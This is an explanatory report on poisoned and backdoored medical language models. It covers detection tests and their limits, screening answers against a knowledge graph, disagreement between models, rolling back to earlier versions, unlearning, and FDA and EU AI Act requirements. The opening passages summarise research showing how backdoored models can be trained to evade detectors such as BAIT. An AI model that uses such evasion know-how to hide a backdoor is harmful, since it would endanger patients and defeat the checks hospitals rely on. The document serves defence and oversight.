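An attacker who knows how a hospital will test a model can train a backdoored model to pass. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that one detector's accuracy on one dataset fell from 100% to 0% when researchers changed how intensively they trained the model on the backdoor. According to Hasan and Hossain, an attacker can also evade the detector BAIT by adding suitable examples to the training data.

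*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports the most encouraging result. The researchers train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't set off the hidden behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn it, and the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. A tester ranks a large, varied set of prompts by how much the models diverge and reads the ones at the top.

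For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels, the divergence was 204 standard deviations above normal on triggering prompts and 3.7 on related prompts that did not trigger it. A backdoor that required two conditions together was harder to detect, with a divergence of 7.0 standard deviations on triggering prompts and 3.7 on related ones. A medical backdoor that requires both a certain drug and a certain kind of patient might be similarly hard to detect.

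The researchers then trained backdoors to keep the model's internal activity close to a clean model's, and report that this couldn't hide a backdoor without weakening it. But they tested only one kind of evasion, and their attacker didn't know which prompts the defender would use for training. They also deliberately included some prompts on subjects near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would have them, but a hospital's own collection might not. Using the method requires the model's files and enough computing power to train the copy.

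Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up several years of US government research on backdoors. They found that searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach, but still call large language models "an unsolved security challenge". Triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a whole conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. A hospital that passes a model after these tests can reasonably say that it found no poison on the topics and features it tried, but it can't rule out a backdoor.

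### Poison, bias or an honest mistake

When a test does turn up harmful answers, their pattern gives some indication of the cause.

| | Ordinary mistake | Bias | Planted falsehood | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Vary with the wording | Lean one way for a group | Repeat the same claim | Appear when the trigger does |
| Subjects affected | Often hard or rare ones | Usually many | One, while related subjects are normal | Whatever the attacker chose |
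| Other developers' models | Often make similar mistakes | Often share the bias | Usually don't repeat the claim | Don't react to the trigger |

Omar and colleagues found consistent biases across all nine models they tested, so a single attacker is an unlikely explanation. A bias that appears in one model but not in the reference models gives more reason to suspect poisoning.

It also helps to read the wrong answers instead of only counting them. In the invented drug example, the clean model would give about 12 harmful answers to 245 questions and the poisoned one about 29. If the 12 contain nine different errors, but 20 of the 29 repeat the claim that the drug is safe in kidney failure, somebody may have planted that claim. A common myth would produce the same pattern, but it has usually been on many websites for years, while a planted claim may trace back to a few recent pages.

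Backdoors can also arise by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", in which a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. A clinical model might learn that notes from one ward nearly always concern dying patients, and change its advice whenever the ward's name appears. From the outside, this is indistinguishable from a planted backdoor, and an attacker who discovers it can use it the same way.

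The fault may also be outside the model. Goh and colleagues warn that hospitals can mistake damage from training for an attack on the running system, and the reverse mistake is just as easy. The tester should repeat the failed questions in new chats with retrieval switched off and any stored instructions removed. If the harmful answers stop, the cause is probably a document or instruction the model was given. If they continue at the same rate, the cause is in the model's parameters.

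## Screening answers in use, responding and meeting the rules

No test before release can rule out a backdoor, so a hospital also has to check the answers a model gives in use. Nobody needs to know the trigger to do this, because the check covers only what the model has written.

### Looking up each claim in a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues, who poisoned language models with medical misinformation, also built a screen for the models' answers. It extracts the medical claims from an answer, turns each one into a triple, such as (metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes), and looks for that triple in a biomedical knowledge graph. If the triple is missing, the screen flags the answer. For example, it should flag the earlier advice to take mesna for diarrhoea, because a sound graph wouldn't link the two.

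According to NYU Langone, the screen works with any language model, runs in near-real time and needs only consumer hardware. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those two figures give the screen's precision, *P* (the share of flags that are correct), with *R* as the share of harmful content caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{1.838 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

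The screen's precision was about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is a different measure, the share of harmless content that the screen flags. A precision of 80% implies a false-alarm rate of 23% if half the test material was harmful, but only 2.5% if a tenth of it was.

In a hospital, harmful answers should be much rarer than in a test. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 20%:

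| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given by the model | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 9 | 198 | 207 |

Only about 4% of the flags are now correct. At two minutes each, a clinician would spend nearly seven hours reading flagged answers to find nine harmful ones, and would probably start dismissing flags long before finishing. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% would produce about 25 false flags instead of 198, which is manageable.

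The screen is more likely to flag a long answer by mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of sound answers that contain ten claims.

A second check, such as comparing flagged answers with the official drug label, could reduce the number of false flags. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, about 8 correct and 20 false flags would remain, assuming the two checks make unrelated mistakes. For patients using a chatbot, the software could withhold a flagged answer and show the label instead, so that nobody has to read the flag immediately. However, patients would then miss useful answers that were flagged by mistake.

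### What the graph leaves out

A claim can be missing from the graph because it is false or because it is new. If a hospital's graph dates from January and a drug wins approval in March, the screen will flag every true statement about that drug. Staff may learn to ignore flags about new drugs, which is where a planted falsehood has the least accurate text to compete with. It would be better for the software to report why a lookup failed:

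| Lookup result | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The graph contradicts the claim | A drug recommended for a condition in which the graph says to avoid it | Withhold the answer |
| The graph has both terms but no link | Mesna for diarrhoea | Withhold it until a clinician has checked |
| The graph lacks one of the terms | A newly approved drug, or an invented disease such as bixonimania | Look for an official source and show it |

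A simple triple also leaves out the dose and the patient. "Ibuprofen may treat pain" is true, but ibuprofen can harm someone with kidney disease. A model also makes no false claim when it omits a warning or always recommends one company's product from several suitable ones. Hospitals therefore still need the fixed rules in their prescribing software, such as maximum doses and pregnancy warnings.

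Abtahi and colleagues recommend building similar limits into the models themselves. Their example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. If poisoning made it produce an anatomically impossible face, a simple rule would detect the error, but the rule would miss a false measurement within the normal range.

One fake abstract can add a false link to a graph, so the same planted paper could corrupt both a model and the screen that checks its answers. The hospital should build the graph from sources other than the model's training text and have someone review new links before the screen uses them.

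### Comparing several models

A hospital can also give several models the same case and see where their answers differ. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) describes a system that does this for diagnosis and shows clinicians the minority answers as well as the majority one. In a trial on synthetic cases, the models produced 58 different alternative diagnoses for one case of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. The trial wasn't about poisoning, and its results show how much models can disagree even when none of them has been poisoned.

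Abtahi and colleagues later proposed using MEDLEY to detect poisoning by looking for changes in the pattern of disagreement between models. The hospital would compare several models, including other vendors' models and the two previous versions of its own, and first measure how often they normally disagree. (The paper says that expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases.) The hospital would then investigate if disagreement rose suddenly for one group of patients or one kind of decision.

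Tracking how often two models disagree could work well for detecting poison that affects many patients. Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of chest X-rays, and a hospital takes 300 chest X-rays of young women a month. It should expect about 12 disagreements a month, and chance typically moves that number by about three. If poison raised the rate to 10%, there would be about 30.

Counting disagreements is unlikely to reveal a rare backdoor. If the trigger appears in one of 10,000 consultations, it adds one disagreement to the 400 that the hospital would expect anyway, and that total varies by about 20 by chance.

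The method also depends on the models having learned from different data. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different architectures, training algorithms and data origins are unlikely to share the same weakness. But many language models learn from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and two medical products from different vendors may be built on the same open model. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of learning a certain falsehood, the chance that three or more learn it is less than 1%. If all five depend on the same web page, and either all learn the falsehood or none do, that chance is 10%, and the models will agree when they repeat it.

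One of the paper's rules for interpreting disagreement could therefore mislead a hospital. Under this rule, when models of different designs agree with one another but differ from older versions, the difference is a sign of legitimate change, such as progress in medicine. A falsehood planted on the web after the older versions were trained would produce the same pattern. Before accepting the change, a clinician should find the guideline or trial that explains it.

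Comparing a model with its previous versions has a time limit too. If a hospital updates its model every three months, the two previous versions go back only six months. If nobody notices the poison for longer than that, all three versions may have been trained on it.

The paper labels these uses of MEDLEY "unvalidated" and presents them as a framework for further research, not a tool ready for hospitals. Nobody yet knows how many alerts MEDLEY would produce, how many would be false or how much it would cost to run several models on every case. A hospital could find out cheaply by running a second model on a sample of cases for a few months and recording the disagreements without alerting anyone.

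### Containing the problem and going back a version

If a model keeps generating false advice that a drug is safe in kidney failure, even with retrieval switched off, the hospital should stop it from answering questions about that drug. If the hospital suspects a backdoor, it should switch off the whole model, because nobody knows which other inputs contain the trigger.

Before anyone tries to repair the model, the hospital should copy its weights, settings, logs and training data. It should also pause scheduled retraining and keep the model's recent notes out of every training set. If the model came from a vendor or a federated project, other hospitals may also be using it, so they need to hear about the problem on the first day.

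An earlier version of the model is a safe replacement only if its training ended before the poisoned data was added. Suppose a hospital released versions in January, April, July and October, the poisoned notes entered the training data in March, and a doctor noticed the bad advice in November. Going back to the July or April version wouldn't help, because both were trained on data that included those notes. Only the January version is free of them, and if the hospital keeps just the last two versions, it would already have deleted that one.

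It makes sense to keep more than a year of old versions, with their hashes and lists of training data, because poisoning may go unnoticed for a long time. The hospital should test the January version on the failed questions before using it. That version's training data won't cover drugs approved since then. If no clean version exists, staff will have to work without the model for a while.

### Tracing the source

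Investigators can start by searching the training data for the false claim and paraphrases of it. The map of data sources should then show which account, site or vendor supplied the examples and when.

A text search for a false claim won't find clean-label poison, which may not contain the claim. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead traces poison with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Investigators can start with a bad answer and rank the examples that may have caused it.

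Finding most of the poisoned data may not be enough. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which an adversary manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining from scratch failed to remove the harm even when the researchers had identified and left out 80% of the manipulated examples. In a training set of 50,000 examples, 100 poisoned ones would remain, and some of the fine-tuning backdoors described earlier needed only about 50.

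A hospital should remove everything from a compromised source, not only the examples it has confirmed as poison. If one contractor supplied 600 of 5,000 notes and 40 of those are clearly false, removing all 600 shrinks the dataset by 12%. That is usually better than trying to judge the other 560 one by one.

### Does retraining or unlearning remove the poison?

The most reliable repair is to retrain without the suspect data, starting from a base model that was never trained on it. This is cheap for a model that a hospital fine-tuned on a few thousand notes, but repeating the pretraining of a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

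The simplest shortcut is to train the model further on clean data. In earlier experiments, this sometimes nearly removed a backdoor, but other backdoors survived every later stage of training. Machine unlearning is a more targeted attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, including further training on the clean data. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. A hospital would rarely be able to identify every poisoned example. They tested the methods on a small image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews.

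None of the methods consistently matched retraining. The table shows results for the image classifier after an attack that poisoned 1,250 of its 50,000 training images to worsen its overall performance.

| Treatment | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, an unlearning method | 84.2% |
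| Retraining only the last layers | 43.3% |
| Reversing the updates from the poisoned examples | 10.0% |

Further training repaired most of the general damage. Reversing the poisoned updates left the model scoring 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Poison aimed at particular inputs was harder to remove. Further training typically failed against it, even when the model's ordinary accuracy recovered. Reversing the updates helped against this kind of poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

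Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoning are hard to undo, and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the parameters in a direction hardly affected by clean examples, which never contain a backdoor's trigger.

The same study found that a standard audit can wrongly suggest that unlearning has worked. The audit checks whether the model's loss on the deleted examples is still unusually low, as it would be for examples it had trained on. Most unlearning methods did well on this test.

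The researchers then tried a stricter one. Before training, they added random noise to some examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they measured whether the model still responded to that noise:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here ξ is the noise added to an example, ε is its standard deviation, and *g* describes how the model's loss changes when the example changes slightly. If the model has no trace of the noise, *I* averages zero. On this test, none of the methods removed all trace of the noise from the image classifier. A developer could mark a few harmless examples this way before training, then use them to check whether an unlearning method works on that model. This wouldn't show whether a real attacker's poison is gone.

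Unlearning can remove some backdoors. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed a backdoor triggered by a simple patch when researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. This probably works because all the poisoned examples train the model to respond to the same patch in the same way, so a few of them are enough to identify the parameters involved. SSD is less likely to work on a collection of unrelated falsehoods.

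Shrinking parameters also damages ordinary performance. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) measured an average accuracy loss of 5.68% with SSD and reduced it to 1.41% with an improved version. The original SSD, one of the eight methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, didn't fully remove their more sophisticated image poison.

*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, concludes that many methods for language models suppress knowledge without erasing it. The knowledge can return in response to specially written prompts or after fine-tuning on harmless data. A hospital might therefore accept a repaired model, then bring back the suppressed falsehood by fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own notes.

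A vendor should treat unlearning as a temporary measure while it retrains the model. It should test the repaired model on the original failures, on reworded versions of them and on treatment plans that depend on the corrected fact, then repeat those tests after fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

### Finding the patients and reporting

The hospital shouldn't wait until the model is repaired to look for affected patients, because some of them may still be taking the wrong drug. If it has kept its logs, it can start as soon as the model is off.

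Suppose the logs contain 40,000 consultations since the poisoned version went into use, and 1,200 of them mention the drug. Software can run those cases through a clean version of the model and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If the advice differs in 90 cases, clinicians can read those charts first. They should then check a sample of the other 1,110, since the clean version makes mistakes too.

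Patients affected by a backdoor are much harder to find when the trigger is unknown. The hospital would have to compare the model's answers with a clean model's for all 40,000 consultations. If two clean models normally disagree on 4% of cases, about 1,600 of the differences would have no connection to the attack. For an image generator, investigators need to list every diagnostic model trained on its images, then the patients whose scans those models processed.

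The hospital should report harm through its usual channels for medical devices and patient safety, and tell the affected patients. Abtahi and colleagues recommend that regulators set up specific procedures for reporting suspected manipulation of medical AI. A useful report would include the model's hash, the dates of use, examples of the wrong answers and the evidence about their source. The hospital shouldn't call the event an attack unless the evidence supports that, because an accidental shortcut in the data can look just like a backdoor.

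### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software, including AI models, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions.

The most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025 marked as nonbinding and not for implementation. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy for device makers, reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and lists data poisoning among the threats that an application for an AI device should now address.

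The FDA's reviewers already ask about data poisoning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. Some of these cybersecurity questions concern products that have only a USB port and never connect to the internet. This is a law firm's impression from its own clients, but a manufacturer would be unwise to submit a device without preparing an answer about poisoning.

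The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices is nonbinding. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding, but only for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It requires their makers to plan for security flaws, provide updates and list the software components. It doesn't mention data poisoning, and the list needn't include the training data.

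FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper creates no current expectations. But the discussion paper raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product, which would help catch poisoning inherited from that model.

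According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could make poisoning more dangerous, because monitoring can work for common errors but may not reveal a rare backdoor until patients have been harmed.

### What EU rules require

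Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding and names data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pretrained components. Abtahi and colleagues say the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing. They are right that Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test, but it does oblige makers to address the threat.

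The obligation hasn't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the medical device regulations. A medical AI product falls into this group only if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

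A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, which may affect some public hospitals. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if technical standards are late.

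Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Makers therefore don't yet have an official standard for how much protection against poisoning is enough.

The requirements could also change for medical devices. *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out a new clause that lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law gives equal or better protection, with decisions due by 2 August 2027. The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed changes to medical device law and to the list in Annex I. A maker planning for August 2028 should check both before relying on the current text.

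### Medical chatbots outside the rules

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers poisoning in more detail than any of these laws, but it is voluntary and mainly supplies definitions.

| Text | Binding? | Names data poisoning? | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | No | Yes | AI-enabled medical devices |
| Section 524B (US) | Yes | No | Software devices that can connect to the internet |
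| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | High-risk AI systems |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Yes | Anyone who chooses to use it |

A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside medical device rules in the US and the EU, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because its maker doesn't present it as a medical product. In the EU, the maker must still tell users that they are dealing with AI. According to Legal 500, developers of general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. A hospital can use that summary to help fill in its data map, but the summary is too general to reveal 250 planted documents.

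Some software made for doctors is exempt from FDA review in the United States too. For decision-support software, the FDA focuses on whether a health professional can understand the basis for a recommendation. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), guidance issued in January 2026 is expected to let more AI tools reach users without that review. An explanation is weak protection against poisoning, since the poisoned models in earlier experiments gave fluent reasons for dangerous advice.

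An image generator that only produces training data is probably not a medical device either. If it were poisoned, the device rules would apply only to a diagnostic product trained on its images.

For all these products, a hospital may have to obtain by contract what the law doesn't require. The contract can define poisoning using NIST's definitions and set a deadline for the vendor to report a suspected case. It should also require the vendor to keep old versions and training records for longer than poisoning is likely to go unnoticed.
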